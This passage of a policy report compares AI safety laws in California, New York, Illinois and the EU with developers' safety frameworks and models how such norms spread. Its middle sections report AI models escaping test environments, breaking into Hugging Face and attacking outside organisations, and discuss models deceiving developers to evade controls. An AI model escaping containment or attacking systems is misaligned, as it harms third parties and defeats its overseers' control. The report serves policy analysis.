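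The full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York uses the same thresholds. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, they cover a handful of companies in practice, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Because the second threshold measures computing rather than ability, a developer that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing could escape the law.

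### Two more states and the European Union

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with definitions, duties and penalties very different from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it, and by March 2026 the amendment had brought it into line with SB 53. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this a "remarkably rapid" example of California's influence. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

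Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which KPMG (2026) describes as based on the two earlier laws. It adds mandatory outside audits. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that the three states coordinated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes all three laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

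The details below come from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report that compares laws, bills and voluntary promises up to June 2026.

| | Incident reports | Outside evaluation | Whistleblower protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | deadline depends on severity | developer discloses whether it used any | yes |
| New York RAISE Act | within 72 hours | developer discloses whether it used any | no |
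| Illinois SB 315 | required | required | yes |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | deadline depends on severity | not required by the Act itself | yes |

These three laws cover nearly the same few companies, whereas each state's seat belt law covered different drivers. A second or third law adds duties for those companies, so no state can serve as a comparison group for another.

CSIS compared nine texts and found that all of them call on developers to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The nine included the voluntary Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. CSIS also found that the American bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. The legislatures therefore mostly wrote into law what the leading developers already did, much as the Spanish Academy prescribed spellings that many writers already used.

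The EU's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Zhu explains that signatories must reassess their safety framework at least every twelve months and send each update, with a changelog, to the AI Office within five business days.

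The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, while California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. The Commission's maximum is $15 million for a company with sales of $500 million and $1.5 billion for one with sales of $50 billion. California could find several violations in one case, but the maximum for each doesn't rise with the company's sales.

### Who published what, and when

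These are the main documents from the five leading developers that have a framework, and from Microsoft, with dates from Zhu's collection.

| Date | Document or legal event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 September 2025 | *California adopts SB 53* |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic's first compliance framework |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI's revised framework |
| 1 January 2026 | *SB 53 takes effect* |
| February 2026 | Microsoft's revised framework |
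| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's revised voluntary policy |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta's revised framework |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind's revised framework |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, alongside its older framework |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI's framework, revised again |
| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic's compliance framework, version 2 |
| 2 August 2026 | *The AI Office's powers begin* |

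Anthropic and xAI published new documents just before California's deadline, xAI two days ahead of it. Of the nine material changes in xAI's December revision, one weakened a commitment, three strengthened one and five were additions. None of xAI's other revisions has such a favourable balance, which suggests that the deadline had some effect on the text.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no new versions of their frameworks until the spring. They weren't necessarily late, because each already had a public framework and, according to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be. Mistral is more likely to be late. It had no public framework in September 2026, more than a year after the EU duties began, though whether it needs one depends on the size of its models.

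The spring revisions are weak evidence that the laws changed anything, because four of the five leading developers with a framework, all but Meta, had also issued a new version between the Paris summit in February 2025 and the day SB 53 became law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does link the newer versions to the approaching American and European deadlines, and calls them fuller. But it adds that they have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

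### Old practice and new duties

Anthropic says much of its compliance framework came from practices it had followed for years. The company endorsed SB 53 and wrote that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning such commitments as models improved or competition intensified. It also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, but two months later it removed that policy's promise to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this, because the law requires a company to follow its published framework but lets the company decide most of the content and change it.

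Anthropic moved some of its promises from its voluntary document to its binding compliance framework, and at least one became vaguer. The voluntary document had described plans for periodic security tests by "expert red-teamers", outsiders who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The compliance framework states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic's announcement did not mention the move.

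A law that makes companies keep their promises can lead them to promise less. Microsoft had committed to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, citing alignment with "regulatory obligations" in its changelog. Twelve months is also the EU Code's minimum, which seems to have led Microsoft to lower its commitment to match. In June xAI dropped its numerical limit on how often a model may lie, six months after SB 53 had made it risky to break such a limit. But the replacement text uses the EU's term "systemic risk", so xAI may simply have been adopting the language of the European rules.

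Binding law has probably also led to some new material. In March 2026 Anthropic added risk levels to its compliance framework for harmful manipulation, which the EU rules cover but the American state laws do not.

Across all the revisions Zhu traced, companies weakened, removed or moved 78% of the commitments they changed before 2026 and 72% of those they changed afterwards. The share of changes that readers could not fully identify from the company's explanation rose from 60% to 67%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so there's no sign yet that the law made revisions stricter or easier to follow.

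SB 53 requires a justification for every material change to a framework, so more explanations should have appeared. Zhu found no published explanation for xAI's June revision, which made 44 material changes. If the thirty-day deadline applied to that revision, xAI appears to have missed it, although Zhu does not accuse the company of breaking the law. Anthropic publishes a changelog for its compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody can check the changelog against them.

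The clearest growth in outside testing during 2026 was voluntary. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS reports that around this time the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The center already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the total rose from two companies to five. SB 53 did not require any of them to sign.

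### Escapes that the law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. By 24 August, according to LawAI, a legal research institute, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents.

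Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's breach, which Wiener calls a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if it does so outside tests meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injures nobody doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions.

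The public therefore learned of the most important failures of the law's first year from announcements that SB 53 did not require. Four organisations made such announcements within weeks of each other. Peer influence may explain the timing, since admitting a breach is easier once a rival has admitted one. The organisations may also have searched their own records after hearing about OpenAI, or their models may all have become capable of escaping at about the same time.

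Nobody outside government can tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are closed to public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), a Californian news site. State officials may share them with the governor and legislature, but companies can have trade secrets removed first. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027.

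### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company was confident it had complied. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model can act on its own for long periods, a question on which its defence depended. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 has turned up since.

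Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group that made the accusation, said the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it. Even that requirement is hard to enforce if a company can defend itself by calling its own plan ambiguous. The Attorney General could still decide that OpenAI's reading was unreasonable, which would give every developer a reason to write clearer plans.

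The European authorities have acted more visibly. By 9 October, within ten weeks of receiving its powers, the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the questions covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

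People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's breaches (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

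The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would be much like police under a secondary seat belt law, who can see that a driver is unbelted but can't stop the car for that alone.

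In the United States, developers also have reason to doubt that state laws will last. An executive order of December 2025 created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. American employers did little after the Civil Rights Act until violations began to have consequences, and a developer that expects SB 53 to be struck down or overridden has a similar reason to wait.

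### Who can report a breach

California relies partly on employees to report skipped tests. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not cover an engineer on another team who notices a danger.

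California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, and failing to follow a published framework is now such a breach. The gap that critics identify is therefore limited to dangers that break no rule, but these matter a great deal when companies write most of the rules themselves.

Suppose 20 people know that a company skipped a test, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it if the law protects them and no chance otherwise. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) if the law protects all 20, but 19% if it protects only four. New York's law has no whistleblower protection, so it does not raise this chance.

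### After the escapes: new laws and proposals

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its own models had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said it wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI may have come to believe in stricter rules. It may also have expected them anyway and wanted to help write them, or wanted its rivals to bear the same costs.

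California soon enacted two laws on outside checks of AI. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In an executive order, Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on both laws, and asked a group of experts how to update the safety laws and how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model.

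The resulting proposals appeared on 18 November. The press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) links them to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Under the proposals, the state would set minimum safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. Developers would have to get independent testing during training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and have a verified plan for shutting down a model. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human help.

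Together, these steps would make outside auditing mandatory. SB 813 and AB 1405 help create a supply of trustworthy auditors, and the November proposals would require developers to use them. Israel's class action law let firms wait to see what happened to others. Mandatory audits would remove that option, though developers would still need enough qualified auditors to hire.

The incidents made politicians willing to propose a shutdown power again. In its analysis up to June 2026, CSIS judged that the "kill switch" of SB 1047 had lost support, and it found none in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Five months later, California's government was proposing one. After Three Mile Island, reactor operators waited twenty months for the approved list of new requirements. California's proposals came about four months after OpenAI's disclosure, but they are only recommendations.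 Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether to act on them.

### How much of a curve one year can show

Formal adoption is the easiest curve to draw, and it is flat. The five leading developers with frameworks had all published them before SB 53 took effect, and the four without one still had none in September 2026. If the law covers only those five, formal adoption was already 100% when it took effect. The saturation level is uncertain, however, because no public list of covered companies has turned up, and Ziosi and colleagues list whom to cover among the choices California still has to make.

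One year is long enough to detect a change in developers' conduct only if the change is very fast. Suppose one of five developers was following some costly safety practice when the duty began. If the practice spread at the rate at which American reactors reduced their emergency shutdowns, a logistic k of about 0.48 per year, adoption would rise from 20% to 29% in the first year, which is still one company or at most two. With a k of 2 per year, it would reach 65%, or about three companies, and anyone counting would notice the difference. But there is no public count of how many developers follow the practices that matter most here, such as keeping models inside their test environments.

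California's incident summaries will not fill this gap by themselves. Reports could increase because models escape more often, because developers detect more escapes, or because developers report more honestly. Swedish police faced the same ambiguity when reports of child abuse rose in the 1990s.

The starting date is also becoming harder to determine. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the AI Office's powers followed in August, and New York's law begins in January 2027. A developer that improves its containment in 2027 could be responding to any of these, or to the escapes of 2026. Estimating p, q and the saturation level together would require at least four of California's annual summaries. The fourth is not due until 2030, and the state may well have changed its definition of an incident by then.

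## What the cases share and where AI developers differ

The table below compares the cases. Years run from the reform, or from the promise or founding date where there was no law.

| Case | Who decides | Duty or option | Enforcement | Share at the start | Years to half / to 90% | Shape | Did conduct follow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish spelling | all writers | duty | none known | 42% | 0.7 / 9 | steep, then flat | counted directly |
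| Israeli class actions | hundreds of law firms | option | none; fees for success | near 0% | 6 / 9 | S | unknown |
| British front seat belts | millions of drivers | duty | fine, but no early prosecutions | about 50% | at once / under 0.1 | step | counted directly |
| American seat belts | millions of drivers, 50 states | duty | often weak | 15% | 6 / 31 | long S made of steps | counted directly |
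| Swedish disapproval of hitting children | parents | duty | no penalty | about 70% | before the ban / 20 | late part of an S | yes |
| Australian social media ban | teenagers and ten platforms | duty on platforms | fines for platforms | unknown | not reached | rise, then fall | mostly not |
| Merit-based hiring, ordered | 74 cities | duty | state order | very low | early / unknown | steep, then flat | unknown |
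| Merit-based hiring, not ordered | 93 cities | option | none | very low | decades | gradual | unknown |
| Grievance procedures | 52 employers | option under a vague duty | weak until about 1972 | 19% | 15 / not by 1983 | first half of an S | little sign of it |
| Joining INPO | a few dozen utilities | option tied to insurance | costlier risk outside | 0% | under 1 / under 1 | step | yes, but late |
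| Fewer reactor shutdowns | the same utilities | duty and peer pressure | regulator and INPO | 0% | 6 / over 10 | shallow S | counted directly |
| AI safety frameworks | 20 signatories | promise with a deadline | none | 15% | 0.7 / not reached | jump, then flat at 60% | unclear |
| Frameworks under California's SB 53 | about five developers | duty | up to $1 million per violation | 100% | already complete | flat | unclear |

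"Half" means half of the total improvement for the reactors, half of about 1,500 suits a year for Israel, and half of adults no longer approving of physical punishment for Sweden. The American starting share is the 15% national rate of seat belt use in early 1985 reported by the CDC, the federal public health agency. Durrant (2018) reports in *Findings of International Research on Law Reform* that 26% of Swedish adults still approved of physical punishment in 1981. A logistic curve through the 1965 and 1999 surveys gives between 27% and 28% for that year, so approval did not drop suddenly around the ban.

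### What goes with speed

The number of people or organizations that have to change hardly predicts how fast a norm takes hold. The shortest and longest times to 90% adoption were both for seat belts, where millions of drivers had to fasten the same kind of belt. A few dozen utilities joined INPO within months, then took more than a decade to finish changing their conduct.

How far a practice has already spread is a better guide. On a logistic curve with rate k, going from a starting share s to 90% takes (ln 9 − ln(s/(1 − s)))/k years. That is 6.8/k from 1%, but only 2.5/k from 42%, where the Spanish spellings stood when the Academy ruled on them. At 42%, more than 60% of the time it takes to go from 1% to 90% has already passed. But a head start isn't essential, since cities under state orders adopted merit-based hiring quickly even though they began with hardly any.

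In most of the quick cases, someone with recognised standing asked everyone to do one specific, easy thing by a known date. Writers changed a few letters, drivers fastened a buckle, and AI developers published a document. In the slow cases, the demand was vague, as with American employers, or the change was optional and each organisation could wait for others to try it first, as with Israeli law firms. Reactor maintenance, which was expensive and hard for outsiders to see, was also slow.

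These features tend to come together, so we can't separate their effects with only thirteen rows. Researchers also mostly measure changes that happened. The American cities are the cleanest comparison because the reform was the same and the main difference was whether the state ordered it. Even there, cities in the states that ordered the reform may already have been keener on it.

Based on this evidence, we would expect AI developers to publish policies quickly and change their testing and containment slowly, which is roughly what they have done so far. If they are a special case, it must be because they are few, move fast, compete with one another, or can easily reverse what they have adopted.

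### Ten deciders or a thousand

Having few deciders does shorten the process, but only at the end. Take a group in which each member adopts independently at a rate of one per year, so that each waits a year on average. In Bass's terms, outside influence p is 1 and peer influence q is 0. When n members have yet to adopt, the next adoption comes after 1/n years on average, because any of them might be next. The average time until the last of ten adopts is therefore

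1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1 = 2.9 years

For a group of a thousand, the same kind of sum has a thousand terms and comes to 7.5 years.

| | 10 deciders | 1,000 deciders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time until half have adopted | 0.65 years | 0.69 years |
| Average time until 90% have adopted | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| Average time until all have adopted | 2.9 years | 7.5 years |
| Spread of the halfway date (standard deviation) | 0.29 years | 0.03 years |
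| Spread of the final date (standard deviation) | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |

The midpoint of adoption stays near 0.7 years whatever the size of the group, and ten deciders reach 90% only about four months sooner than a thousand. Almost all of the time saved comes after that, because a group of ten probably won't include any of the few very slow adopters found in a group of a thousand.

A small group reaches full adoption sooner than a large one, but whether this matters depends on the practice. Each driver who puts on a seat belt is safer at once, so a country gets most of the benefit long before the last driver complies. But if one careless AI developer could cause a disaster for everyone, what matters is when the last developer adopts the practice.

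The date when the last decider adopts is also hard to predict. For ten deciders, the standard deviation is over 40% of the average wait, compared with 17% for a thousand. Four times out of five, the last of ten would adopt between 1.6 and 4.6 years after the start. The date when half have adopted is about ten times less certain for ten deciders than for a thousand. Even a forecaster who knew the adoption rate of AI developers exactly could be wrong by more than a year about when the last one adopts.

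In a small group, a change in membership can also shift the adoption rate. If eight of ten developers follow a practice and an eleventh enters the industry without it, the share falls from 80% to 73%, even though no developer has dropped the practice.

### When the others watch a leader

AI developers don't decide independently, and this can move the middle of the curve as well as the end. Suppose one of the ten is a leader whom the other nine watch, and each follower adopts at a rate of 0.1 per year before the leader adopts and 1 per year afterward.

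If the leader adopts on the first day, the fifth follower adopts after 0.75 years on average and the last after 2.8 years. If the leader never adopts, the fifth follower takes 7.5 years and the last takes 28. The followers are equally willing in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes from the leader's choice alone.

Frontier AI development has only one such group, with perhaps three leaders, so their choices would not average out and make the total follow a smooth, predictable curve, as they would in a country with a thousand such groups. Similarly, when economists tested laboratory groups of twenty for tipping points, either nearly everyone in a group switched to the new norm or hardly anyone did.

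Recent events suggest that AI developers can follow one another in adopting safety norms or in abandoning them. Other organisations disclosed containment failures within weeks of OpenAI, and three large developers besides Anthropic have weakened or dropped promises to pause. These companies also faced the same competition, and some may have changed their promises before Anthropic did, so copying is not the only explanation. Still, the intentions of the two or three largest developers are probably a better guide to the next few years than a curve fitted to all twenty signatories.

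### Time counted in model releases

For an AI developer, model releases may be a better measure of time than years, because at each release the company either follows a safety practice or doesn't. Three major releases a year is an assumption, since release schedules vary.

INPO's inspectors visited each nuclear plant about every two years, and the utilities had made 90% of their improvement after roughly five visits. If organisations learn from each round of inspection or testing, an AI developer could go through five rounds in twenty months. If they need a certain number of years however many rounds they go through, the same improvement would take a developer more than a decade, as it did for the utilities.

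The right measure depends on what is holding the practice back. Developers improve their tests by using them, so testing should improve with each release. But the utilities took until 1985 to agree on common safety indicators, and more frequent inspections would not necessarily have made them agree sooner. More frequent model releases will not make legislatures pass laws faster or universities train auditors faster.

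The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay makes a related argument about organisations that use AI. A new tool can become available to everyone overnight, but people still need time to change how they work. For example, electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. AI developers are much younger organisations and will probably need far less time. But after a developer writes a containment policy, its engineers still have to rebuild the way they run tests, much as factory owners had to reorganise work after buying motors.

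Counting releases also gives a better idea of a delay's effect. If ten developers take an average of one year to adopt a safety practice, and each releases three models a year, they will release about 30 models without it. That delay is short compared with the history of American seat belts, but it covers about 30 release decisions, and the later ones will tend to involve more capable models.

A fast-moving industry may also have to change a practice before the practice has finished spreading. The spelling "cuando" is the same today as in 1815, and drivers still fasten a seat belt much as they did in 1983. But a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice reveals little about whether an AI agent can break out of its test environment.

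Let a be the yearly rate at which developers without the current version of a practice take it up, and x the yearly rate at which those who have it fall out of date. The share F who are up to date stops changing when a(1 − F) = xF, which gives

F = a/(a + x)

If developers take six months on average to catch up (a = 2) and a version lasts a year (x = 1), the share settles at 67%. If a version lasts six months (x = 2), it settles at 50%. A count of developers that had ever adopted the practice would eventually reach 100%, even though a third or a half of them would be using an outdated version at any moment.

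Researchers could avoid part of this problem by counting the developers that achieve a purpose instead of those that use a particular method. For example, they could ask whether outside experts have tried to break the containment of each developer's newest model. That question would still make sense if the method changed, although the answer would depend on how hard the experts tried.

### The cost of going first

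A driver loses nothing to other drivers by wearing a seat belt, but an AI developer that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a rival that skips them. The same problem can affect research standards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats adopting stricter standards as a coordination problem in which whoever moves first is at a disadvantage.

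Suppose a set of tests costs a developer $20 million. The delay costs it up to another $100 million in lost sales, in proportion to the share of rivals that skip the tests. The developer values the lower risk of an accident at $60 million. If it goes first, it pays $120 million and makes a loss. If all its rivals run the tests too, it pays only $20 million and comes out ahead. It breaks even when the share F of rivals that run the tests satisfies

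20 + 100(1 − F) = 60

so F is 60%. Below that share, each company holds back, even though all of them would gain if everyone ran the tests.

Even if a company were certain to be fined $1 million, California's maximum for a single violation, the break-even share would fall only from 60% to 59%. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly sales is $1.5 billion. A 4% chance of paying that fine would be an expected cost of $60 million, enough to make the tests worthwhile even if all the company's rivals skipped them. This example uses invented costs but the actual maximum fines.

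History gives the first-mover argument some support. According to the Knight institute's essay, companies have often competed by cutting safety, for example in meatpacking, mining and steamboats. The essay argues that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety.

The essay's account of self-driving cars is a counterexample. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became both the leader in safety and a commercial success. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay concludes that safety helped decide which companies succeeded.

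That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a handful of companies in an industry where a regulator could take away a licence and anyone could see which company's car had crashed. The essay contrasts this with social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a product and TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. AI developers will probably face both situations. Investigators could trace the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's models, but they may never know how much a chatbot contributed to a fraud.

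The nuclear utilities had an easier time cooperating. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980) is the transcript of a briefing that INPO's leaders gave that March. INPO then had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. Its president, Dennis Wilkinson, a retired admiral, wanted each inspection team to include someone on loan for a year or two, who would then return to their utility having seen good and bad practice at many plants.

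William Lee, INPO's chairman, said that President Carter had urged the agencies that set electricity prices to let utilities recover their safety spending promptly, so customers could end up paying for the improvements. Most utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so lending an engineer to INPO did little to help a competitor.

AI developers have some similar links. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and several of the largest developers share safety practices through the Frontier Model Forum. But no public agency guarantees that they can recover the cost of safety tests from customers. An engineer who inspected a rival's systems might also see its most valuable secrets, so a body like INPO for AI would probably need inspectors who don't work for a competitor.

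A shared fear of accidents could overcome the first-mover problem more quickly. In the example, if an accident raised the value of lower risk from $60 million to $130 million, every developer would run the tests whatever its rivals did. Three Mile Island had much the same effect on the utilities. AI developers are not known to have set up a joint inspectorate with INPO's powers since the escapes of 2026.

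### Normalisation of deviance

Some American drivers stopped wearing seat belts after they had started, although the S-shaped curve assumes that nobody gives up a practice once they adopt it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations can also give up a practice without ever deciding to. Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a rule because nothing bad has followed from them so far.

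The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger. After earlier flights, engineers had found erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company Morton Thiokol warned that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by then it expected the engineers to prove that it was unsafe. NASA went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

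NASA's record justified much less confidence than it seemed to. The shuttle had completed 24 missions without losing a crew, but even if the chance of disaster had been 12% per flight, there would have been about a 5% chance of 24 successes in a row. The record could therefore rule out only very high risks. An AI developer that has released twenty models without a disaster has even less reason for confidence, because each new model differs from the ones before it.

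Barkett and colleagues describe four causes of this drift. Commercial pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, and past success makes it look unnecessary. The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who make decisions, and regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee. Boeing's 737 MAX shows how the causes can combine. Engineers gradually gave a minor piece of flight software more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the federal regulator. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019.

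The people involved in such cases usually think they are acting responsibly, and they may complete every required procedure, so a count of formal adoption shows almost no sign of the drift. An AI developer can keep its safety framework unchanged on its website while its staff learn to ignore a warning that would once have stopped a release.

To allow for quitting, let x now be the yearly rate at which adopters give up the practice. The Bass equation becomes

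dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − xF

If p is zero, so that only peers exert pressure, adoption levels off at 1 − x/q instead of 100%. With q = 0.5 and x = 0.1, the ceiling is 80%. If x rises to 0.3, the ceiling falls to 40%, and if x is larger than q, the practice dies out. Adding steady outside influence of p = 0.5 raises the ceiling at x = 0.3 from 40% to 74%.

Under normalisation of deviance, x would probably grow with each year that nothing went wrong. Adoption would then rise, peak and decline. Near the peak, the curve would look just like ordinary saturation.

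Drift isn't inevitable, however. Hansard puts seat belt use among British drivers at 93% to 95% in every survey from February 1983 to October 1987, even though a driver who makes a thousand trips without a crash could easily conclude that belts are unnecessary. American cities also rarely abolished merit-based hiring once they had adopted it.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. But they chose their own three disasters, including Three Mile Island, because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so these cases can't show how often drift leads to disaster. They also concede that they can't prove AI developers are drifting, since weaker safety frameworks could equally come from companies learning what works.

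They suggest using timing to tell the difference. Companies that are learning should revise their frameworks after new safety information, while companies that are drifting should revise them after competitive events, such as a rival's release. This test is sensible but hard to apply. If a developer has four rivals and each releases three major models a year, a rival releases a model every month on average. A revision on a random date would then have about a 63% chance of falling within thirty days after a release (1 − e^(−12 × 30/365)). With only about a dozen revisions on record, such coincidences would hide any real pattern.

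The content of revisions may be more revealing than their dates. Barkett and colleagues expect drifting companies to entrench clauses that let them adjust to competitors. Some developers have done this with their promises to pause, which is some evidence of drift. But competition and experience can both contribute to the same revision, and Anthropic and its staff cited both when it dropped its promise.

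### Where the comparison holds

The pressures that spread practices among law firms and employers also affect AI companies. The safety frameworks of G42 and Microsoft, for example, contained every element METR had found in the three earliest frameworks. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one in aviation, so that developers can learn from each other's failures without waiting for a public disaster.

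AI safety has also become a profession with its own journals, conferences and standards, much as personnel management did. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles that publishers, funders and laboratories could apply to safety research. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Ten papers checked by one reader aren't enough to establish a precise rate, but the contrast is familiar. Researchers can discuss limitations quickly on their own, while independent checks require another team's time and money.

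AI companies also know more about organisational failure than NASA or Boeing did before their disasters. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that awareness is enough if safety staff answer to managers under pressure to release models. They recommend giving safety teams the power to delay a release and barring those managers from overruling them.

AI developers probably resemble the other cases most closely inside each company. A chief executive can adopt a policy in a day, but whether the company follows it depends on many engineers, who decide whether to report a strange result or stop a test. So although only a few companies have to adopt a policy, many people may have to change what they do. In the earlier calculation, a company with a thousand engineers who each took a year on average to adopt a new practice would wait 7.5 years for the last of them, even if its chief executive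 signed the policy on the first day.
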